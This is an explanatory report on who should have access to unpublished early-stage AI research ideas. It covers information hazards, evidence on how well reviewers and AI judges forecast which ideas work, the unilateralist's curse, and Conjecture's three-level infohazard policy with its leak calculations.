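# Governing Access to Unpublished Early-Stage AI Research Ideas

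## What an early-stage research idea is and why access to it is limited

An early-stage AI research idea is a hypothesis, method or preliminary result that its holder has neither published nor fully tested. It may be a new way to train a model, a guess about why a safety technique fails, or an encouraging result from one small experiment. Many such ideas fail, but a few change what AI systems can do, and it is hard to tell at the start which ones will.

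AI researchers have traditionally published quickly and put their code, and often their trained systems, online for anyone to use. Some leading companies now withhold findings for months or permanently. Someone therefore has to decide who may see an unpublished idea and who may build on it. This may be a research director, a funder or a government official, but it is often the person who had the idea.

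Decisions about access are hardest when one idea could advance both capability research and alignment research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

### How an idea differs from a paper, a dataset or a model

An early-stage research idea has no settled form. It may exist in a notebook, a chat message, a few lines of code or somebody's memory, and often in all of these at once. By contrast, a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer runs, and a dataset is also a file. An organisation can keep either on guarded servers and log everyone who opens it. A finished paper is only text, but its authors have tested its claims and written it for strangers.

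*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), from the research institute RAND, comes closest to a formal definition. It describes "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights, raw datasets and anything already public. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished insight that gives its holder better AI for the same computing power. Early-stage ideas are a broader and less certain category, because nobody yet knows whether they improve anything.

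Research insights range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. The short ones are harder to protect because one person can memorise them and copying them takes almost no effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak one. Short ideas can also be very valuable, such as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or talk at a party.

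A thief who steals model weights has a working system from the first day. A stolen idea instead offers a way to build better systems, possibly several generations of them, but it is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to do so or can sell it to a group that does.

Early experiments can need only modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis found that about half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Showing that an idea still works at full scale takes far more computing capacity, and many ideas fail at that scale. So a person outside the large companies can find an important method and get some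 evidence for it, but be unable to establish how important it is.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that released information cannot be taken back, and that trying to hide it afterwards may make things worse, whereas a withheld finding can still be released later. The paper says this asymmetry should count when the consequences are very uncertain. It should, but withholding can also do harm that a later release does not undo. Another team may publish first, and alignment researchers who could have used the idea go without it in the meantime. How much is lost by waiting depends largely on what RAND researchers call shelf life, the time for which an innovation gives an advantage, which can be weeks or years. If the shelf life is short, withholding an idea for a year may use up most of its value to its holder.

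### Motives for restriction

Safety researchers most often discuss limiting access as a way to prevent harm. An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause harm or help someone else cause it. Wasil and colleagues describe several ways a published AI finding could lead to catastrophe. A malicious group may use it, or a careless developer may use it to build a system that nobody can control. Even if nine groups in ten are cautious, the tenth is the most likely to build and deploy the dangerous system, and publication helps it as much as the others. Publication can also bring more groups close to the front of the field, which puts pressure on all of them to cut back on safety work. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the "Chinchilla" scaling laws paper, on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build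 powerful language models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, presents an economic model in which publication can reduce racing. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead by doing more research, but its discoveries still bring the shared hazard closer for everyone, itself included, so each lab has reason to slow down. In a version with three labs, removing only the contest to be first leaves the research share at 0.33%, while full publication can lower it to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose if they coordinated. Keeping findings private gives labs a reason to speed up again, and publishing after a delay restores part of the contest.

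Wasil and colleagues worry about how many groups can join the race, while the model describes how fast a given set of labs will move. Publication could slow the existing labs and add new ones at the same time, and neither work measures which effect is larger. The model also requires everyone to publish everything immediately, which labs are far from doing, so it offers little reassurance to a single researcher deciding whether to publish alone. If only domestic labs are to share, somebody still has to keep foreign labs out.

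Companies keep some research quiet to stop competitors from benefiting from it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI for this reason.

Individual researchers care about credit. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes conference publication as a bargain in which authors gain status and better job prospects but give up control over what others do with the idea. After publication, they can demand only a citation. Before publication, they can't demand even that, and another team may complete or publish the work first, which researchers call scooping. Researchers worried about scooping therefore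 want to keep an idea secret until they publish it, and then want as many people as possible to read it.

Governments are concerned about rival states, because a country short of chips can make up part of the gap with better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power. (The company's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run; analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million.) Citing the same rivalry, the essay series Situational Awareness argues that labs need years to prepare proper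 security for model weights but should already be guarding their algorithmic secrets.

A restriction can serve one of these motives and defeat another, as with DeepMind's six-month embargo. According to reporting that Nolan cites, the new rules also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. That protects the company but withholds information that users and outside safety researchers would need. Six months is also an odd length for an embargo meant to prevent harm, since a hazardous method does not become safe after that time.

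The embargo may also have made it harder for the company to attract and keep staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical hiring, found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But current and former employees also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the figures cannot isolate the embargo's effect.

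National secrecy creates similar conflicts. A rule that keeps an idea from a foreign competitor also keeps it from a foreign alignment researcher who might have found its flaw, and the person who had the idea may never get public credit. When a company withholds a method because it is dangerous, the method is usually commercially useful too, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage. Anyone judging a restriction should ask for the motive to be stated, because it determines who ought to have access and when the restriction ought to end.

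### The case for openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Bostrom, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society and considers the longer-term effects complex. The distinction is useful because a lab can publish a safety technique without disclosing a capability, at least when the two can be separated.

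Error-checking is probably the strongest of the usual arguments for openness about an untested idea. The idea's author has the most invested in it and may be badly placed to see what is wrong. Outside readers find mistakes, try to reproduce the result and sometimes already know that it failed elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues favour tighter policies on balance, but they accept these points and add that secrecy can keep independent safety researchers from testing a system for flaws. Openness also speeds up the field. Shevlane borrows an image from the philosopher of science Michael Polanyi, in which research is like many people assembling one jigsaw puzzle. Researchers who have never met can combine their work if they can see what others have already done.

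How much speed should count depends on how much danger one expects. Wasil and colleagues accept that restriction may delay the benefits of advanced AI, but think the delay would be small and partly welcome because it gives safety research more time. A reader who thinks catastrophic risks are remote will see the same delay as a loss. Restriction could also concentrate power. Keeping knowledge inside a few leading firms reduces risk only if those firms are responsible, and Wasil and colleagues concede that the concentration could be undesirable if they are not. The RAND report takes no side on whether to spread or control general-purpose insights, and calls the choice highly contested.

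*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, that researchers treat openness about evidence separately from openness about capabilities. A team could give its prompts, weights or test records to vetted outsiders, who would check the result without making the dangerous parts public. This suits a finished study, which has such materials to share, much better than a two-sentence idea, because a reader who understands the idea well enough to check it can usually also use it.

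### Why earlier rules dealt mostly with models and papers

The debate over restricted AI research became prominent in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a system that produced coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI withheld the full trained model because it feared malicious use, but released a much smaller version and a technical paper. It then released larger versions in steps, a procedure known as staged release. By the time it released the largest one, other groups had released bigger language models.

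Shevlane studied this episode and two later ones through 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. In one, OpenAI kept GPT-3, the successor model, on its own computers and let customers use it through an interface. In the other, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began to review submissions on ethical grounds. In 2020, NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers; it flagged 13 submissions for ethical review and rejected four of them. The interviewees were not a random sample, and Shevlane suspects that the people who answered were more interested in risk than their colleagues, but the account of how the rules worked does not depend much on who answered.

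All three schemes governed something finished. To explain why this was easier, Shevlane distinguishes tools from information. When a company runs a model on its own machines, the model is a tool that others borrow, and the company can watch how they use it, forbid some uses and cut off a customer. Someone who shares information has none of these controls, because the recipient knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything.

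OpenAI therefore controlled access to the GPT-3 model but published the research behind it. Its staff took seriously the concern that the GPT-3 paper and related papers on scaling laws, which measured how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size, would show competitors what to pursue, and they delayed the papers before publishing them. The AI researcher Connor Leahy told Shevlane that practically all the damage from GPT-3 was done at the moment of publication. That is one person's estimate, and an extreme one, but Shevlane records several Chinese groups building similar models afterwards. The estimated $5 million cost of training GPT-3 still gave OpenAI some protection, which a method that someone can try on eight chips would lack.

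OpenAI's policy staff also found it hard to predict a paper's effects. One interviewee described internal discussions full of abstract arguments for and against publication, with little to settle them. Those discussions were about completed papers with measured results, whereas with an early-stage idea, the people deciding do not yet know whether the result is true.

### A worked case

A hypothetical researcher works alone, on a grant, studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. The researcher accidentally discovers a change to the training procedure that makes models generalise much faster. Models trained this way do remarkably well on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the method could be valuable for alignment. It also lets a small model trained on a single workstation match a commercial one many times its size, and anyone could apply it to capability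 research with almost no extra work.

The researcher has few contacts in the field and nobody to confide in as a matter of course. Telling the right person might help alignment research a good deal, and telling the wrong one might hand a shortcut to every developer in the world. Real cases are seldom this stark, but the same decisions come up in milder ones:

1. Is the method as good, or as dangerous, as it looks? Results from one workstation do not show that the gain survives in large models.
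2. If an organisation takes the work in, who there should learn the whole method, and who only that it exists?
3. How can the researcher check a stranger's competence, interests and reliability before telling them anything?
4. How can that person judge the method without being able to take it? A reviewer cannot value an idea unseen and, having seen it, can use it without payment or credit, a problem known as the disclosure paradox.
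5. Should a second organisation hear of it, and on what terms? A shared private repository for such work is one possibility.
6. Does the law of the researcher's country, or of the reader's, limit who may be told?
7. Is it safe to ask an AI system for help with the method, when that means giving the idea to the system's operator?
8. Is it worth telling anyone at all? Keeping quiet is the easiest course for someone without connections, and it leaves alignment researchers without the method.

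## Judging whether an untested idea is promising or dangerous

Anyone who decides who may see an untested idea is guessing whether it works and what people would do with it if it did. A rule such as "only five named people may see promising capability ideas" is less precise than it looks, because someone has to judge which ideas are promising before anybody has run the experiment.

Most of the evidence on such forecasts concerns promise, and it is discouraging. Much less exists on danger.

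### How far experts agree about finished papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two committees, which reviewed them independently. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Seven years later, the two organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, reanalysed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). After correcting the scores for harsh and generous reviewers, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions peculiar to one reviewer. They then compared the scores with citations. Among 414 accepted papers, they found practically no relationship (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those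 with better scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of importance, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to see. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether reviewers can pick out the few ideas that matter most.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers at the 2021 conference. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. A different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed least on which papers to choose for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers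 were on both lists.

Authors were no better at judging their own work. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, though the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

All these people were judging complete papers, with results. Someone deciding who can access an early-stage idea has less evidence and is looking for exceptional ideas, and the committees agreed least about which papers were exceptional.

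### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. The study used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system, which reviewers had already scored as written proposals. Each of 43 researchers chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

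The AI system's ideas fell from an overall score of 5.4 out of ten to 3.4, and the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The AI ideas scored higher on paper and slightly lower in the end, though that final difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

The more important result for access decisions, reported in an appendix, is that an idea's overall score on paper barely correlated with its score afterwards (−0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones). For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so those that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. With about twenty ideas in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest real relationship. Different reviewers scored the two stages, and the usual disagreement between reviewers could also have hidden one. Still, these results give no sign that the first ratings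 could have separated the good ideas from the bad.

One reason, judging from the reviewers' comments, is that many of them scored ideas before the experiments on the assumption that the ideas would work. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and then described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. Such a score mixes the chance that an idea works with its value if it does. Someone deciding on access should ask for separate estimates of the two, because an idea with a 10% chance of working may still need guarding if it would be dangerous when it worked.

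Experts also struggle with the simpler task of predicting which of two competing ideas will score higher on a set of standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas from their own areas, with five researchers per pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Using only the best performer in each topic, chosen after the fact, raised accuracy to 60%. The pairs came from a deliberately difficult subset, so experts may do better on ordinary ones.

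The team also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool for older papers. It got 29 of the same 45 right. On the full set of 1,585 pairs it reached 77%, while leading models of the time without that training did about as well as guessing. The test most like an access decision used 33 comparisons built from unpublished ideas. The trained model got 21 of them right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 8% of the time.

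### AI systems as judges in 2026

Newer models can usefully predict experiment results without special training, at least on small problems. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose changes to working solutions for eight old machine-learning competitions. Five leading models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes.

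The conditions were easier than those of most access decisions. The models saw the existing code, its score and the exact code for the proposed change, and the three strongest models did worse without the code for the change. Each experiment ran for at most 15 minutes, and none involved training a large language model.

All five models also underestimated large effects. When an improvement was twice the typical spread in outcomes, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 times the spread. This is partly sensible, since an uncertain forecaster should lean towards the average, but it means a rare large gain will tend to look ordinary to anyone screening ideas in advance. In one case, Opus 5.5 expected a change to a dog-breed classifier to make it clearly worse, but the change clearly improved it.

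*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 existing AI judges on pairs of ideas extracted from recent papers. The best judge for each measure agreed with conference decisions 62.8% of the time and with citation counts 60.6% of the time. A model the researchers trained for this task reached 67.8% and 72.4%, and is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines without sharing the idea with an outside company. However, agreement with conference decisions is a weak standard because two committees would accept very different papers. Like the NeurIPS reviewers of 2014, most of the existing judges could separate very weak submissions from the rest but had trouble telling good ones apart.

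Citations have a different flaw as a standard. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which describes a judge trained on citation data, warns that papers with high potential may attract few citations at first. A judge trained on early citations may therefore undervalue the unusual ideas that someone deciding who gets access most needs to identify.

Xin and colleagues also tested whether AI judges recognise ideas that have already been published, since there is little point in restricting access to public knowledge. They disguised 50 published ideas and gave them to four judges, which each rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as new. One system found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated every idea as novel. A person should therefore search the literature before restricting access to an idea. Xin and colleagues add that nobody should use their data or models to evaluate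 ideas that pose safety risks, although an access committee might most want them for that purpose.

AI systems are still worse than people at the related skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which AI agents wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what human communities published the following year. The proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. If that is typical, the specific method is the scarce part of an idea and the most worth guarding.

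### A screening example

These errors are worse when important ideas are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder receives 1,000 untested ideas, 20 of which would substantially change what AI systems can do or how safe they are. Suppose also that reviewers flag 70% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980.

The reviewers flag 112 ideas, of which 14 are important, and miss six other important ones. Only one flagged idea in eight is important, even though the reviewers are right about 90% of the ordinary ideas.

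| Who screens the 1,000 ideas | Share flagged of the 20 that matter | Share flagged of the other 980 | Total flagged | Flagged and matter | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel, at the assumed rates | 70% | 10% | 112 | 14 | 6 |
| Two independent panels, and both must flag | 49% | 1% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One panel, at NeurIPS 2021 rates | 49% | 15% | 157 | 10 | 10 |

The second row shows the effect of a funder adding a second panel. Half of the ideas flagged by both panels turn out to matter, but requiring both to flag an idea raises the number of missed ideas that matter from six to ten. Real panels share blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

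The rates in the last row come from Beygelzimer and colleagues. In 2021, a paper had about a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and about a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. If reviewers identified important ideas only as well as one committee's decisions predicted the other's, about one in sixteen flagged ideas would be important. The assumed rates of 70% and 10% are therefore probably optimistic.

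At these error rates, a flag is a good reason to look again but a poor reason to restrict an idea permanently. The response should take little effort and be reversible, such as a short hold while somebody runs a test. Reversibility is also the best argument for starting with secrecy, as the AI company Conjecture does with possible capability ideas, provided that somebody later releases the 98 wrongly flagged ideas. The absence of a flag is weak evidence too, since six of the 888 ideas that passed would still matter and nobody would be watching them.

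### Danger as a separate judgement

An idea can be promising without being dangerous, or dangerous without being promising. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning might be very valuable and hard to misuse, while a trick for removing a model's safeguards might have no scientific interest and do harm as soon as it gets out. Even a failed idea can be dangerous, for instance if the way a safety technique fails shows attackers how to defeat similar ones.

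Judging danger also takes different knowledge from judging promise. A machine-learning researcher may be able to tell whether a method is sound but not know who would want to misuse it, what resources they would need, or whether anyone could defend against it.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides rare evidence of how well people agree about which research is worrying. Two sets of committees reviewed the same papers and could flag them for ethical concerns. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so they agreed more than chance would predict. Still, they agreed on only about an eighth of the papers they flagged, compared with about half of the papers they accepted. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, and the concerns covered much more than catastrophic misuse,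 so a panel with a narrow question and clear instructions might do better.

None of the studies above tests whether anyone can predict the harm an idea will do. Wen and colleagues could check a forecast against a measured result, but predictions of harm are harder to test because, if a committee keeps an idea secret, nobody learns whether it would have caused damage. People who judge danger therefore get little chance to learn from their mistakes.

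### The catastrophic risk questionnaire

Without a track record to rely on, a committee can at least make sure that it has considered the obvious problems. Wasil and colleagues drew up ten questions for researchers at an AI lab to answer before a major decision to share information. The lab's leaders then read the answers, possibly with a review board that includes safety, governance and security staff. In condensed form, with notes on how each question applies to an untested idea, they are:

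1. What harm could come from the work, its release or the attention it attracts, and how could the team reduce it? The team should answer as if the idea works, and estimate separately how likely that is.
2. How might the decision raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, which the questionnaire suggests defining as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses? The team imagines that a catastrophe has followed the release and writes down how it happened. If any version is at least somewhat plausible, the team should consider another form of release.
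3. Would the work speed up the race towards powerful AI? To check, team members imagine that a rival had released it first, and ask whether it would have helped them or put pressure on them to hurry.
4. How would the public react, and could the work feed unjustified hype? This matters less for an idea that only a few people will see.
5. What would happen if every group released work of this kind? One small efficiency trick may be harmless where a habit of publishing them all is not.
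6. How much would the work help the least cautious developers? For a short idea that needs little equipment, the answer is usually "as much as anyone else".
7. What good is the release supposed to do? A team that cannot name anybody who would use the idea for safety has a weak case for sharing it.
8. Could the team achieve most of that good without full disclosure, for example by telling selected safety researchers or sharing one particular result? An idea two sentences long may have no harmless part to share.
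9. Has the team consulted outsiders about the decision, and have colleagues tried to find fault with the plan? Outsiders need to know something about the idea to be of any use, so this step is itself an access decision.
10. Is there anything else that the team is unsure about?

The team then writes down what it proposes to release, to whom, when, how and why, and how it will prevent leaks and monitor what happens.

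Almost any advance in capabilities could meet the bar in Question 2, because an inventive person can describe a somewhat plausible catastrophe that might follow from it. A team that applies the question literally will therefore restrict nearly everything. The questionnaire has no scores and no rule for turning answers into a decision, so a team that wants to restrict less must set its own threshold.

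Wasil and colleagues acknowledge a bigger weakness, that researchers may fill in the form as a formality. If they never seriously consider acting differently, the form does little except make everyone feel safer. Researchers may also use it to justify a decision they have already made. Safety checklists have reduced accidents in surgery and aviation, but some of those consist of definite steps that somebody either has or hasn't taken. Researchers can much more easily write a paragraph about race dynamics without thinking seriously about them, and even convince themselves that they have.

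A few habits would make this harder. Someone other than the idea's author can draft the answers before the main experiment, when nobody is yet attached to the result. The team can also state in advance which answers would make it hold the idea back. If it cannot think of any, the form will not affect its decision. Wasil and colleagues recommend involving a review board while a project is still a proposal, since changing course is harder after the work is done.

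### The unilateralist's curse

Careful judgement inside one group doesn't help much if several groups have the same idea and any of them can release it. Suppose ten groups have an idea that ought to stay private, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten keep it private is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

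The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. An idea can get out even when every group is careful and wants the best for the world, because the group with the most optimistic view of it decides for all the others.

The figure of 65% depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If they all reason the same way from the same evidence, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release falls to 10%. Real AI groups read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so the true figure is probably between the two. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody will point out a mistake that all the groups share.

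Assuming that every group has the same 10% chance of releasing the idea can understate the risk. If one group has a 60% chance and the other nine have about 4% each, the average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one group releases it rises from 65% to 73%. Persuading the one careless group may therefore be more useful than making the other nine slightly more careful. The number ten is also a guess, because groups that keep an idea secret don't usually announce that they have it.

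Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group that could release an idea other groups also hold should give weight to what those groups would decide, and not act on its own view alone. They describe three ways to do this. The groups can talk and pool their evidence before any of them acts. Where they can't, each can correct its own judgement for the fact that a group inclined to release when others are not has probably overestimated the benefits. Or they can defer to a collective decision, such as a majority vote or the ruling of a shared institution, even when they disagree with it.

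Talking to other groups, correcting one's own judgement and deferring to a shared body all have drawbacks when the idea is secret. Talking reveals at least that one has something to talk about. Correcting one's own judgement needs no contact with anyone, so it is the most practical option for a lone researcher, but it depends on a guess about how many others are in the same position. Deference only works if the groups trust the body, and its rules matter a great deal. If every group had to consent before a release, the most fearful group would decide for everyone. With ten groups, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a good idea would be blocked 65% of the time.

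### The two judgements in the worked case

The lone researcher with the faster training method has to judge both its promise and its danger without help. The measured gain is better evidence of promise than any reader's impression, but it comes from a single workstation and from the person with the most reason to believe it. The most mundane explanations for the gain deserve attention first. For example, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would make a small model look as good as a large one.

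The researcher can check such things without telling anybody. For example, suppose that among the 112 flagged ideas from the screening example, 90% of the ideas that matter pass a rerun with fresh data, compared with 20% of the others. About 13 of the 14 that matter would pass, along with about 20 of the other 98, so an idea that passes would have about a 39% chance of mattering, up from one in eight. (These rates are assumptions too.) Trying the method on models of several sizes would show whether the gain shrinks as models grow, although a workstation can only run fairly small models.

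The high scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may only mean that the model generalises better and so does better on tests, including tests of good behaviour. The whole case for sharing the method with alignment researchers depends on whether it makes models safer or only more capable, which the researcher doesn't yet know.

To judge the danger, the researcher should assume that the method works and then answer the questionnaire. The answers are bad because the method would speed up the AI race and help a careless developer as much as a careful one. The answer to Question 8 doesn't make the problem easy to solve, because the part that is useful for alignment is also the dangerous part.

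A 39% chance would be weak grounds for announcing a breakthrough, but it is ample reason to withhold an idea a little longer, because a short delay does little harm and a release can't be undone. Judging whether an idea is promising therefore calls for a different standard of proof from judging whether it is dangerous, which is the practical reason to make the two judgements separately.

The researcher should also consider who else may have the method. If one person found a simple change by accident on ordinary equipment, others can find it too. Perhaps others have tried it and seen it fail in larger models. Perhaps some have it working and are keeping quiet, in which case an urge to post it online is the kind of warning sign that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe. Or perhaps nobody has noticed it yet, and somebody less careful will. The researcher can't tell which of these is true,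 but the last possibility is a reason not to rely on silence permanently.

The sensible course for now is to keep the method private, run the checks the researcher can do alone, and record when to reconsider the decision and which results would change it. If the gain survives those checks, finding out whether it holds at a scale the researcher cannot afford will require sharing the method with someone else.

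## Setting access levels inside one organisation

Suppose the researcher with the faster training method takes it to an alignment organisation with 30 staff. If all 30 learn the method, any of them might find its flaw or leak it. If only two learn it, their colleagues may spend months on a problem the method already solves.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out a procedure for such cases. The London start-up worked on alignment and expected some of that work to reveal ways of making AI more capable. Its policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and excludes information that is merely embarrassing. The company wrote the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies.

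### The three levels

Under the policy, every project is secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves one level towards public |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list, who may include outsiders | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the whole company | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
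| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Conjecture told staff to use the private level sparingly because it is unclear exactly who it covers. A list of names is easy to check, but the membership of a group such as "us and one friendly organisation" changes whenever either organisation hires somebody.

The levels apply to projects and code repositories more than to single ideas, which the company found very hard to keep track of. Restricting a whole project covers more than necessary, but it leaves staff with fewer secrets to remember. However, an early-stage idea that comes up over lunch has no project yet. The policy therefore makes any new project secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Anyone can ask for a project to be made secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Even so, somebody first has to notice that the idea might matter, which reviewers are bad at doing.

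Conjecture also counted some facts about published work as hazards. Staff were not to reveal that the company used, or was even interested in, a known technique for training networks faster. Many such techniques are in print but few turn out to matter, so outsiders could learn from a competent team's choice which ones deserve attention.

### The access list and the coordinator

Each secret or private project has an access list, which records who knows about the project and what they may tell other people. Everything related to a secret project is secret unless the members have agreed in writing on an exception. Members may tell colleagues that they work on a secret project, but nothing more. Members who are asked directly whether they are hiding something should admit that the policy exists and explain the reasons for it.

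Conjecture acknowledged that the list is a small security risk, since anyone who steals it learns whom to approach. The company accepted the risk because people can't follow a need-to-know rule without knowing who already has access. Apart from the list, it preferred staff to discuss restricted work aloud and avoid writing it down where possible. This gives a thief less to copy, but it also leaves less evidence of who thought of what, which matters to a researcher worried about credit.

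One person, the coordinator, is on every list, and is therefore the only person sure to know everything the company is working on. The coordinator also settles doubtful cases. At Conjecture this was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. The version of the policy on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), sets the order of succession by job title, starting with the chief executive, followed by two other executives and then the research leads.

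### How a person joins and how a level changes

To add someone to a secret project, its members go through these steps:

1. A member suggests the person to the project leader.
2. The member then informs everyone on the list, and each of them can object.
3. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides.
4. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still refuse, but should do so only on the basis of private information about the person.

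The candidate hears nothing until the end of the process. Under the company's guidance to staff, an employee who meets a useful expert at an event that will soon be over should still wait, but may meanwhile ask how far the expert has got with similar ideas. The guidance describes the delay as intentional.

Private projects have a lighter procedure for sharing information. A member checks whether anyone in the other person's group already knows it, explains the hazards and who else has access, and tells colleagues after sharing it.

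When a project starts, the coordinator and the project leader discuss what it covers, where it has been written about, who knows about it and who should. If they make it secret or private, they move all existing notes into a restricted folder. The process for tightening an existing project's access level is much the same, except that the person proposing the change has to justify it. Everyone who already knows about the project then goes on the list, with those who will not be working on it in a separate section. This is sensible because someone who leaves a project still knows what it was about.

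Relaxing a level is much harder, as the table shows. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still recruiting the trusted outsiders who would vote on making private work public. It was considering four alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. To vote, they would have to learn about any project they did not already know about, so even asking for permission to publish it would widen access.

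### What follows a leak

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior executives, would be fired immediately. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was deliberate and show the reasoning to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would decide, possibly with outside reviewers.

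People who leaked by mistake could expect leniency, particularly in the first months, because Conjecture wanted to hear about mistakes quickly and fix the rules that had allowed them. They were supposed to tell the project leader and the coordinator before approaching the people who had heard the leak. This order makes sense because listeners who are anxiously asked to forget a remark learn that it was important.

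None of these measures recovers the information, and dismissal deters only people who want to keep their jobs. The company admitted that with other organisations it relied mostly on the threat of a permanently ruined reputation, which it thought was strong enough while alignment research remained a small field.

### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture justified the policy with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The company concluded that secrets shared with all staff will leak. The calculation supports this at 95% and 90%, but at 99% the secrets are more likely to be kept than leaked.

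The table extends the calculation to other group sizes.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |

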